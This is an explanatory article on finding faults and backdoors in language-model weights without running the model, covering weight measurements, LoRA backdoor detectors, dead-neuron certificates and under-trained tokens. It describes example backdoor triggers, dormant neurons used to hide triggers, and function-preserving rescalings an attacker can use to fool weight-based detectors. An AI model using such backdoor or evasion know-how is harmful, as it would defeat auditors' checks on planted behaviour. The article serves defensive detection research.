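# Static Inspection of Neural Network Weights: What Can Be Found Before a Model Is Run

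## What it means to inspect a model without running it

Static inspection means searching for faults in a trained neural network by analysing its stored numbers, without running it. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, consists of hundreds of millions or billions of these numbers, called weights, and a short program that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Behavioural testing, the usual way to check a model, runs that program on chosen inputs and judges the outputs. Static inspection instead examines how large the weights are, how they line up with one another, and how they differ from the weights of another model.

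Demand for static inspection comes mostly from the sharing of models. Developers upload models to open repositories such as Hugging Face, where strangers download them, and a malicious uploader can plant behaviour that appears only on one secret input. A tester who does not know that input will probably never type it. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, add that running every upload on test prompts is too slow for a repository with thousands of them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, worries that running a suspect model is itself a risk, because the model may do harm on an input nobody has guessed. The file contains all the weights, but it is much less certain that an inspector can recognise a fault in them.

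### What a weights file holds

Many open models come in a format called safetensors. According to the format's manual on docs.rs, each file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of every tensor (block of numbers) in the file. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows an entry from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for a tensor named "h.10.ln_1.weight" that holds 768 numbers of 32 bits each. The name indicates that the tensor belongs to a normalisation step in block 10. The file does not label the individual numbers within the tensor.

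A separate configuration file specifies the architecture. It takes up 726 bytes of the 1.52-gigabyte download of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. For a larger Qwen3 model, the configuration on Hugging Face lists 36 layers, a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens (words, fragments of words and punctuation marks) and a width of 4,096, the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model. The example below uses the text "The capital of Peru" and follows its last token, "Peru", through the steps that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lays out for the transformer, the design that nearly all language models share.

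The program first looks up the token's row in the embedding table, $W_E$, which has one row for each vocabulary item. In this model, the table has 151,936 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 622 million weights. The row for "Peru" is the initial value of a vector called the residual stream. Each later part of the model computes something from this vector and adds the result to it.

Before each such computation, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, called the gain. Each step has only 4,096 gains at this width, but a gain of zero removes its coordinate from the computation that follows.

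Attention then brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has four attention matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, and divides them among parallel units called heads. For the token at position $i$, a head computes

$$a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O.$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $d_h$ is the width of the head, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how strongly the position of "Peru" draws on the position of "capital", while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes from that position.

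The rest of the layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which computes $\mathrm{MLP}(x)=g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$ at each position separately, where the non-linear function $g$ acts on one number at a time. Each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ detects one pattern in the vector $x$. Its response, after $g$, is the activation of one neuron, and the program adds the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$, multiplied by that activation, to the residual stream. Many recent models, including Qwen3, have a second input matrix that works as a gate. Most of the weights are in the MLPs. Each layer of the 36-layer Qwen3 has about 151 million MLP weights and 42 million attention weights.

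After the last layer, the unembedding $W_U$ turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary item, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same table for the embedding and the unembedding. A 28-layer Qwen3 whose configuration is also on Hugging Face does this, while the 36-layer model has a separate unembedding table with another 622 million weights. In very small models, the embedding can have more weights than the rest of the model combined. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* puts the embedding at 170 million of that model's 270 million weights.

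The file contains all these matrices and gains, but not the vectors $x_j$, the shares $a_{ij}$ or the neuron activations, which the program computes only when it runs on some text. An inspector can still multiply matrices from the file. For every token a head might draw on, the product $W_EW_VW_OW_U$ roughly shows which next tokens the head would then favour. It doesn't show how often the head draws on that token in real text.

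### Norms, singular values and cosine distance

Most static methods rest on a handful of measurements. Take a toy embedding table with three tokens and two numbers for each:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\4&-3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The norm of a row is its length, $\|w\|=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$, so the three rows have norms 5, 5 and 1. A row much shorter than the others can be a sign of an under-trained token, a vocabulary item that appeared rarely or never in the training data. The Frobenius norm of the whole matrix is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, here $\sqrt{51}\approx 7.14$.

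Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite ones. Between $(4,3)$ and $(4,-3)$ it is $1-7/25=0.72$. Between $(4,3)$ and $(0,1)$ it is 0.4. The first vector of that pair is five times as long as the second, but length does not affect cosine distance.

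Singular values describe how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Multiplying $W$ by the unit vector $(1,0)$ gives $(4,4,0)$, which has length $\sqrt{32}\approx5.66$. The unit vector $(0,1)$ gives $(3,-3,1)$, which has length $\sqrt{19}\approx4.36$. No unit vector comes out longer than 5.66 or shorter than 4.36, and these two factors are the singular values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The directions are easy to spot here because the toy matrix has perpendicular columns. For a real matrix, a standard routine called singular value decomposition finds them. The squares of the singular values add up to 51, the square of the Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm measures the total amount of stretching, and the singular values show how it is divided among directions.

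Detectors often use that division. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute, among other things, the largest singular value's share of the total, $\sigma_1/\sum_j\sigma_j$, which is 0.56 in the toy matrix and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme on backdoors called TrojAI, lists a related quantity, the stable rank $\|W\|_F^2/\sigma_1^2$. For the toy matrix it is $51/32\approx1.6$ out of a possible 2.

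Singular values also have the advantage that they don't change when a matrix's rows or columns are shuffled. This matters because the order of the neurons in an MLP is arbitrary and, as Reese and colleagues point out, an attacker can easily shuffle it. However, Ferrando and colleagues note that one can also fold the normalisation gains into the matrix that follows them, which leaves the model's outputs the same but generally changes the matrix's norms and singular values. Because many different sets of weights can compute the same function, an unusual value may reflect only how the weights are written.

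### How far the likeness to software goes

Programmers make the same distinction when they check ordinary software. Static analysis examines code without executing it and can catch a fault on a path that no test happens to take, while dynamic analysis observes the program as it runs. But source code comes with variable names, types and sometimes comments, while a weights file has names only for whole tensors. A more serious difference is that code can be checked against rules. Most languages treat integer division by zero as an error, and a specification may state what a function should return, but nobody can say what values row 40,000 of an embedding table should contain.

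A network that keeps misclassifying one category may contain a backdoor or may just be badly trained. Reese and colleagues describe false positives of this sort as a major issue throughout the TrojAI programme. Without a specification, an inspector mostly looks for what is unusual, which requires something to compare the network with.

### Backdoors, adapters and detector scores

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular pattern in the input, the trigger, switches on. In Khilar's worked example, a model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Put the words "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the general idea as a conditional rule for the output $y$ on an input $x$:

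$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_t(y\mid x)&\text{if the trigger } T \text{ is in } x\\ p_b(y\mid x)&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p_b$ is the normal behaviour and $p_t$ the planted one. "Quartz ledger:" comes to four tokens, and the 49,152-token vocabulary of Khilar's main test model allows about $6\times10^{18}$ sequences of that length. Blind guessing is hopeless.

Backdoors can also hide in LoRA adapters. To make one (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation), a developer freezes a base model and trains only a change to selected matrices. The file stores that change as two thin factors,

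$$\Delta W=BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}}\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d_{\text{in}}}.$$

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank $r=16$, the adapter's two factors hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The weight update $\Delta W$ has at most 16 non-zero singular values, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute from a 16 × 16 matrix. This takes very little compute. In their example, a poisoned adapter makes the model print "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears.

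A detector gives each model a score and flags those that score above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models it flags at that threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen faulty model above a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. TrojAI made AUC the main metric after early detectors were often right but assigned inaccurate probabilities to their verdicts.

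The false-positive rate matters more in large-scale screening than a good AUC might suggest. In a repository of 10,000 adapters, 10 of them poisoned, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms and at most 10 true ones. Small test sets cannot rule out a 1% rate. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 and no false positives in each of three model families, with 50 clean test adapters per family. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 5% would flag none of 50 clean adapters about one time in thirteen.

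### Where the boundary runs

A static method never runs the suspect model, but it may run another one. Khilar's method uses what each token's vector has become by a given layer. To get these vectors, it runs the base model, which the inspector already trusts, on five neutral sentence openings, each followed by every vocabulary item in turn. This takes under fifteen minutes for 50,000 tokens on one graphics processor, and the inspector can reuse the results in every later inspection.

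A method can require a model's weights and still not be static. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) needs the model files but works by running the model, so it belongs with behavioural testing. Reese and colleagues list analysis of the Hessian under weight analysis, but it isn't static under a strict definition either. The Hessian describes how the model's loss, its error on some data, curves as the weights change, and computing the loss requires running the model on inputs.

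Static inspection looks for behaviour encoded in the values of the weights. A model file can also carry ordinary malware that runs when someone loads it, but Microsoft leaves that threat to conventional malware scanners. Reese and colleagues likewise set aside backdoors in a network's architecture, reasoning that a buyer can compare the network definition with well-known published designs.

### Four levels of access

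How much an inspector can find depends heavily on what they have besides the suspect model, so any detection rate has to be read together with the inspector's level of access.

At level 1, the inspector has only the checkpoint, meaning the suspect model's saved weights and configuration. The inspector can therefore only compare parts of the model with each other, such as one token's row with the other rows, or one layer with its neighbours.

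Level 2 adds a reference model, usually the base that someone fine-tuned (trained further on narrower data) to produce the suspect. The weight difference, $\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{reference}}$, isolates what the fine-tuning changed. Reese and colleagues judge that this makes detection significantly easier. Models trained from scratch have no natural base to subtract, because they start from different random weights and end up with very different weights. TrojAI trained its models from scratch where it could, partly to keep the problem hard. A LoRA adapter is already a $\Delta W$, so anyone who has the adapter gets most of the benefit of level 2 without downloading the base.

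Several clean fine-tunes of the same base bring the inspector to level 3. They help because the weight difference of an innocent fine-tune has a pattern of its own. Khilar ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly $\Delta W$ acts on each token, did this for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, and found that the two rankings correlated at 0.78. Most of what the raw ranking picks up is thus a property of the base. Khilar's remedy is to replace each token's raw score $s(k)$ with a standard score,

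$$z(k)=\frac{s(k)-\mu(k)}{\mathrm{sd}(k)},$$

where the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $\mathrm{sd}(k)$ for token $k$ come from comparisons among the clean fine-tunes. Five of those, plus a separate reference, are enough.

At level 4 the inspector has a labelled collection of clean and faulty models and can train a classifier to tell them apart. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrate on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each model family. TrojAI built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. Its early image-classifier rounds each supplied about a thousand labelled models with no common base, so level 4 does not always include a reference model. Later rounds released far fewer training models, in some cases one clean and one poisoned, to push teams towards detectors that would generalise. Any classifier at this level may not generalise, because it learns from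 faulty models that somebody had to make. A high score on held-out models made the same way is weak evidence that it will catch an attacker who works differently.

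## Faults that follow from the weights by calculation

Some conclusions about a checkpoint follow from its stored weights by arithmetic, so they require no reference model or labelled collection. For example, a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero adds nothing to the residual stream on any input. The inspector does not need to choose a threshold or estimate a false-positive rate. However, few of the questions people most want answered about a model can be answered this way.

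### Damaged files and degenerate rows

Shape errors are the easiest to catch. The configuration implies a shape for every tensor, and if the header of the weights file lists a different shape, one of the two files is wrong.

Finding invalid numbers requires a scan of the whole file. Number formats reserve some bit patterns for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of operations such as 0/0. Arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so one NaN in an MLP's output matrix corrupts one coordinate of the residual stream at every position. The next normalisation step uses the length of the whole vector, which spreads the NaN to all the other coordinates. Anyone who runs the model will notice. But a NaN in one row of an embedding table that is not shared with the output layer does harm only in texts that contain that row's token. A scan of the file finds this NaN even if behavioural tests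 never use the token.

llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models on personal computers, can scan a model's weights for invalid values such as NaNs when it loads the model. The change that introduced the scan, *add basic tensor data validation function*, leaves it off by default, but the tool that compresses models to lower precision always runs it. A model that passes the scan can still produce NaNs when it runs, because calculations with finite weights can give a number too large for the format (a common 16-bit format stops at 65,504). Modular's *Accuracy issues*, a troubleshooting guide for software that serves models, describes the usual symptom as gibberish or a sudden collapse in quality, with nothing in the logs to show where the problem began. It recommends a check that runs along with the model.

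The effect of a zero or duplicated row depends on which table it is in. If two embedding rows are identical, the model processes their tokens identically as input. If two rows of a separate unembedding are identical, their tokens always get the same score. An all-zero unembedding row gives its token a score of zero on every input, but the model can still produce that token, since the other scores may all be negative. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) shows how to prove that a token can never get the highest score. Zero and duplicated rows don't by themselves show a mistake, since developers often pad a vocabulary with spare entries to suit the hardware, and duplicates among those entries are harmless.

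### A certificate for dead units

A more interesting derivation concerns neurons that can never fire. It works for ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone, and it relies on the normalisation step before the MLP. In most recent models this is RMS normalisation, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. The result, $\hat x$, has length $\sqrt d$ whatever the text, where $d$ is the width of the model. (A small constant in the divisor, there to prevent division by zero, can only make it shorter.) If $\gamma$ is the vector of gains that the model then applies, $w$ the neuron's incoming weights and $b$ its bias, the input to the ReLU is

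$$z=w\cdot(\gamma\odot\hat x)+b=(w\odot\gamma)\cdot\hat x+b\;\le\;\|w\odot\gamma\|\sqrt d+b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths. The unit outputs zero whenever $z\le0$, so it is dead on every possible input if

$$b\le-\|w\odot\gamma\|\sqrt d.$$

In a model of width 1,024, $\sqrt d=32$, so the bound for a unit with $\|w\odot\gamma\|=0.5$ is −16. With a bias of −20, $z$ never rises above −4, and the unit is certainly dead. With a bias of −3, $z$ could reach 13 if $\hat x$ pointed exactly along $w\odot\gamma$. Whether any text makes $z$ positive depends on all the earlier layers, which the test does not cover, so this unit may be alive or dead.

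Older models use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned shift $\beta$. The normalised vector still has length at most $\sqrt d$, so the same test works with $b+w\cdot\beta$ in place of $b$.

A similar argument can show that a unit is always on and is therefore a linear function. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which the inputs, weights and bias are all non-negative, so the weighted sum plus the bias must be too. The paper's rewrite of such units is exact for real numbers, but in single-precision arithmetic it changes the scores by about $3\times10^{-5}$.

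Rounding can greatly affect a network's behaviour if someone designs the network to exploit it. In single precision, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ comes to 0, and in double precision it comes to 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use discrepancies like this to build networks whose behaviour changes with the hardware or the order of operations. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed network's behaviour. The dead-unit test is less vulnerable to rounding if the inspector requires a margin. For the unit with bias −20, adding 1,024 products in single precision can introduce an error of about 0.001, which is far smaller than the margin of 4.

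A tighter test takes the earlier layers into account. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam do this for small ReLU networks in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They model each unit as either on or off and solve an optimisation problem to find the largest value its input can take. If that maximum is negative, they delete the unit. They also merge always-on units whose incoming weights are combinations of one another. They prove that the smaller network gives the same output on every permitted input.

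In handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units each, trained with a mild L1 penalty (which pushes weights towards zero), the method could remove an average of 18.6 units from the first layer and 11.1 from the second. Without the penalty, it could remove none at any of the three widths tested. The method also takes a lot of computation because it solves a problem for every neuron, which according to *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) does not scale to large networks. Calculating interval bounds through several layers takes less computation, but the bounds get looser with depth.

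### Why the test seldom settles anything in current language models

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, note that most recent architectures use gated MLPs, mostly with smooth activation functions. Their equations for the gated block have no biases. Smooth activations and the lack of biases both make the certificate harder to establish.

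With $b=0$, the condition holds only if every entry of $w\odot\gamma$ is zero. Otherwise, reversing $\hat x$ reverses the sign of $z$, so the unit is on for half of all directions. A smooth function such as SiLU, $\mathrm{silu}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$, is nonzero for every finite negative input. At $z=-5$ it gives −0.033.

An inspector can instead bound how much a neuron is able to contribute. A gated neuron has two incoming weight vectors, $w_g$ for the gate and $w_u$ for the part that the gate multiplies, and a vector $v$ of outgoing weights. Since $|\mathrm{silu}(z)|\le|z|$, the length of what it adds to the residual stream is at most

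$$d\,\|w_g\odot\gamma\|\,\|w_u\odot\gamma\|\,\|v\|.$$

At width 1,024, with norms of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.1, the bound is about 0.01, and no text can make the neuron contribute more than that to the residual stream. If all three norms are 1, the bound is 1,024, which is too large to rule anything out. Whether a low bound makes a neuron negligible depends on the length of the residual stream at that layer, which the file doesn't contain. A contribution of 0.01 is negligible if that length is 50, but may not be if it is 0.1. In practice, the formula can show that neurons with near-zero weights have little effect, and I expect little more from it, so the counts of dead neurons in the literature come from running models.

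### Units that stay silent on a body of text

The best-known count of silent neurons is from Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They ran Meta's OPT models, which have ReLU units and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia text, code, legal documents and other material, and recorded which neurons ever fired. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never fired. The silent neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

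"Dead" here means that a neuron did not activate on any input tried. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that such a neuron may respond to a pattern too rare to have come up. This is quite plausible, because they also found 5,351 neurons in the 66-billion-parameter model that detect only a few particular tokens, usually variants of one word, and each of those would have looked dead on text without that word. If tokens were independent draws, we could be 95% confident that a neuron inactive on 20 million of them activates less than about once in 7 million tokens of similar text. This bound would not apply to text that somebody has chosen deliberately.

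Counts of dead neurons are lower in newer models, but the definition of "dead" also changes. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, examined the first, middle and last layers of several models on five datasets. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23% of neurons were always exactly zero. For models with smooth activations, they counted a neuron as dead if its value stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. By that definition, 22% of neurons were dead in the first layer of Phi-2 and practically none in Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. The last three use SiLU, which returns −0.27 for an input of −1, so a gate that never opens can still count as alive. The near-zero figures may therefore be due as much to the threshold as to the models.

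Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, used a relative criterion on two more recent models, both trained with the Muon optimiser. A neuron counted as dead if its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median and it also received almost none of the training signal. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons qualified, mostly in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer did. The dead neurons were almost exactly the same on web text, code and mathematics, which makes it less likely that they specialise in some kind of ordinary text. Dewulf and colleagues call the result preliminary because one can't tell from a trained model whether a neuron lacked training signal throughout or settled early on a stable feature.

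### When a dead unit matters

A neuron that detects a secret trigger is designed to stay silent on ordinary text, so a count like Voita's cannot distinguish it from a harmless neuron that can never fire. A certificate can rule out such a detector when no amount of ordinary text can. A ReLU unit that passes the dead-unit test can never fire, so it cannot be part of a backdoor in the model as it stands, and deleting it does not change any output.

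An attacker can also exploit silent neurons. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, show that someone with write access to the weights can make a few "dormant" neurons, whose removal barely affects ordinary predictions, carry a hidden trigger. That definition does not require small norms, so a search for small weights would not find all the candidates. A high count of dead units does not suggest an attack either, since the models with high counts above had ordinary training histories.

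Otherwise a dead unit is wasted capacity, and it isn't clear how much that waste hurts performance. Dewulf and colleagues designed their optimiser, Aurora, to prevent dead units. A model of 1.1 billion parameters averaged 57.2 on eight benchmarks when trained with Aurora, compared with 56.0 with Muon. But a simpler variant that also eliminated dead units averaged 55.5, so preventing them can't fully explain Aurora's gain.

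### The same function written with different numbers

Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can change their norm without changing what the unit contributes. For example, a unit with incoming weights (0.3, 0.4), bias −0.2 and a single outgoing weight of 2 computes 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 on the input (1, 1) and contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by 10 raises the norm of the incoming weights from 0.5 to 5. If the outgoing weight is also divided by 10, the unit computes 7 − 2 = 5 and still contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1. The contribution stays the same on every input, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

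This is a function-preserving change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines the strict version as a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. Shuffling the neurons of a layer is another example, if each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of the 36-layer Qwen3 has 12,288 MLP neurons, and the number of ways to order them has about 45,000 digits.

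Shuffling works with any activation function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that rescaling works only if multiplying the activation function's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. SiLU lacks this property, since silu(1) is 0.73 and silu(10) is almost exactly 10 rather than 7.3. Gated models can still be rescaled in part, because $w_u$ enters the formula linearly. Multiplying $w_u$ by 10 and dividing $v$ by 10 leaves the output unchanged, as long as the gate stays as it is.

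Attention weights can also change without affecting the model's output, and in more ways. A head uses $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through their product, so replacing them with $W_VM$ and $M^{-1}W_O$, for any invertible matrix $M$, has no effect on the output. The singular values of $W_V$ alone can therefore be almost anything, while those of $W_VW_O$ stay the same. The same is true of LoRA adapters, so it is better to compute singular values from the product $BA$, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do, than from the two factors. In the unembedding, adding one fixed vector to every row shifts all the scores equally, and the softmax cancels the shift. The length of an unembedding row is therefore partly arbitrary, but the shift preserves the differences between rows.

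For the MLP, the table shows which common measurements stay the same. The last column refers to multiplying the normalisation gains into the next matrix and then setting the gains to 1.

| Measurement | Shuffling neurons | Rescaling a neuron | Folding in the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of one neuron's incoming weights | same | changes | changes |
| Singular values of an MLP input matrix | same | changes | changes |
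| Weight difference from an unaltered reference model | changes | changes | changes |
| Verdict of the dead-unit test | same | same | same |
| Bound on a gated neuron's contribution | same | same | same |

An attacker can therefore alter the measurements in the first three rows without affecting the model's behaviour. Sorting the neurons before a comparison undoes the shuffling but not the rescaling. These measurements can still be informative about a model that nobody has tried to disguise, because ordinary training doesn't arbitrarily rescale neurons by a factor of 10.

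## Surveys of released language models: under-trained tokens

Ordinary training can leave some tokens under-trained, and an inspector can often see this defect in the raw weights. The embedding row of an under-trained token tends to differ from the other rows in length or direction. Unlike the dead-unit test, an unusual row doesn't prove a fault, so its value as evidence depends on what researchers found when they checked released models.

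### How SolidGoldMagikarp turned up

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding such tokens by accident. They had clustered the embedding rows of GPT models and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre to see what the cluster was about. The same few strings kept coming up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", though they were unrelated to the clusters. Many of these tokens had rows among the closest to the average of all 50,257 rows. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that these rows had the smallest norms.

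When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". A GPT-3 model responded to similar requests with evasions, insults and unrelated words. A test of every token in the vocabulary found 374 that ChatGPT could not repeat properly. About 241 of these were pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics", while the other 133 or so were truly strange.

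Many of the strings look like Reddit usernames, fields from online shops or log entries from games. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that OpenAI built the vocabulary from scraped web text and then trained the models on more carefully selected text that may have left out those sources. The models would then have a token for each of these strings but almost no examples of its use.

### Why a vocabulary contains tokens the model never meets

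Most language models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts with single bytes and counts how often each neighbouring pair occurs in a sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, counts again, and continues until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. The developers then train the model with this fixed vocabulary, often on different text. A username that occurs thousands of times in the sample can get its own token even if it never appears in the model's training text.

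BPE also keeps the intermediate tokens it creates while merging. For example, it forms " TheNitrome" on the way to building " TheNitromeFan". If the shorter string occurs only inside the longer one, the finished tokenizer always outputs the longer token, and the shorter one goes unused.

A single file can create under-trained tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, the main survey of the problem, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens of the code model StarCoder2 to one document that repeated mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. They traced several other tokens, about Swiss German dialects, to a file of solutions to a word game.

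### Checking the tokenizer

Land and Bartolo first check the tokenizer, without using the weights. They convert each token in the vocabulary to text and the text back to tokens. If the original token does not come back, it is unreachable, meaning that no ordinary text will produce it. This check is useful for finding configuration mistakes. In Cohere's Command R models, over 1,400 manually added emoji tokens were unreachable, and their embedding rows also looked untrained. Google's Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported a similar problem with tokens for HTML tags.

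An unreachable token may still have been trained. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has over 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, and many of them seem to have occurred in training. This is partly because the tokenizer software changed, so the same text can produce different tokens in training and in use. Land and Bartolo leave unreachable tokens out of the later steps because they cannot write a test prompt that contains them.

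### Ranking tokens by their rows

The second step ranks the remaining tokens by a measurement on the weights, and the right measurement depends on whether the embedding and unembedding are tied.

In a model with separate tables, a training step changes a token's embedding row through the gradient only if the token appears in that step's input. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay coefficient $\lambda$, the norm of a row that the model never uses goes from $\|e_0\|$ to

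$$\|e_T\|=(1-\eta\lambda)^T\,\|e_0\|$$

after $T$ steps. For $\eta=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.1$, 100,000 steps reduce it to about 5% of its initial value. Rows in regular use shrink too, but their gradient updates counteract this. The shortest rows are therefore the main suspects, and the inspector doesn't need to know any untrained tokens in advance.

Whether a low embedding norm indicates an under-trained token depends on how the developers implemented weight decay. The research group EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX and the Pythia models with software that applies decay only to weights that the current step uses, so unused rows keep their initial values. Those values are typically small, and Land and Bartolo found that low norms still predicted under-training in these models. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, and Land and Bartolo could not use the norm there, so they used the unembedding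 instead.

Every training step changes every row of an unembedding, whether or not the token occurs. If $h$ is the final vector at some position, $p_i$ the probability that the model gives to token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others, plain gradient descent changes the row $u_i$ by

$$\Delta u_i=-\eta\,(p_i-y_i)\,h.$$

For a token that is never correct, $y_i$ is always 0, so each step moves its row slightly further in the direction opposite to $h$. All unused rows receive nearly the same updates and end up pointing in roughly the same direction. In a tied model, the same rows also serve as embeddings, so they do not simply shrink to zero. Land and Bartolo therefore average the rows of some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders or bytes that never occur in valid text, and rank all the other rows by cosine distance from that average.

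Suppose that the average untrained row is $(-1,0)$. A suspect row $(-0.9,0.1)$ has length $\sqrt{0.82}\approx0.906$, and its cosine distance is

$$1-\frac{(-0.9)(-1)+(0.1)(0)}{0.906\times1}\approx0.006.$$

An ordinary row $(0.6,0.8)$ has length 1 and a cosine distance of $1-(-0.6)=1.6$. The two rows have almost the same length, so ranking by norm would hardly separate them, but their cosine distances differ greatly.

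Land and Bartolo also tried subtracting the average unembedding row first, since a component shared by all rows affects these distances but not the token probabilities. This made no consistent difference across seven models. The number of tokens that later failed the behavioural test rose from 3,161 to 3,310 in Gemma 2B and fell from 63 to 54 in Mistral 7B.

### The behavioural test and how well the ranking does

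The static ranking only orders the candidates, so in the last step Land and Bartolo run the model to test them. For each token in the top 2% of the ranking, they give the model three prompts in which that token is the obvious continuation. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly, shows many identical examples with the token, and stops just before the next repetition. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on all three prompts.

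The best evidence for the ranking comes from OLMo v1.7, because its developers provided the number of times each token occurred in training. The measurements on the rows correlated strongly with these counts, and not only for the rarest tokens. Land and Bartolo also ran the behavioural test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, and 191 failed. Of those, 175 were among the 993 most suspicious tokens, so testing only that 2% would have found 92% of the failures. About one in six of the 993 failed, compared with about one in 3,000 of the rest.

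Some of the other 818 candidates may also be under-trained. The test is strict, and Land and Bartolo note that some tokens that pass it still cause errors in normal use. The test can also wrongly confirm a token as under-trained. In Jamba, a hybrid model from AI21, the weights clearly indicate that the start-of-text marker occurred in training, yet the model gave it a probability of only about $10^{-8}$. A marker that appears only at the start of an input is never the correct next token, so this low probability is weak evidence of under-training.

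### How much models differ

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Vocabulary | Embedding and unembedding | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | tied | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | separate | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | separate | 10 / 993 |
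| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | separate | 178 / 993 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | separate | 32 / 639 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | separate | 462 / 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | separate | 2,450 / 2,966 |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | tied | 75 / 5,012 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | tied | 3,161 / 5,117 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | tied | 800 / 5,117 |

(OLMo's figure varies between 175 and 179 with the measurement.)

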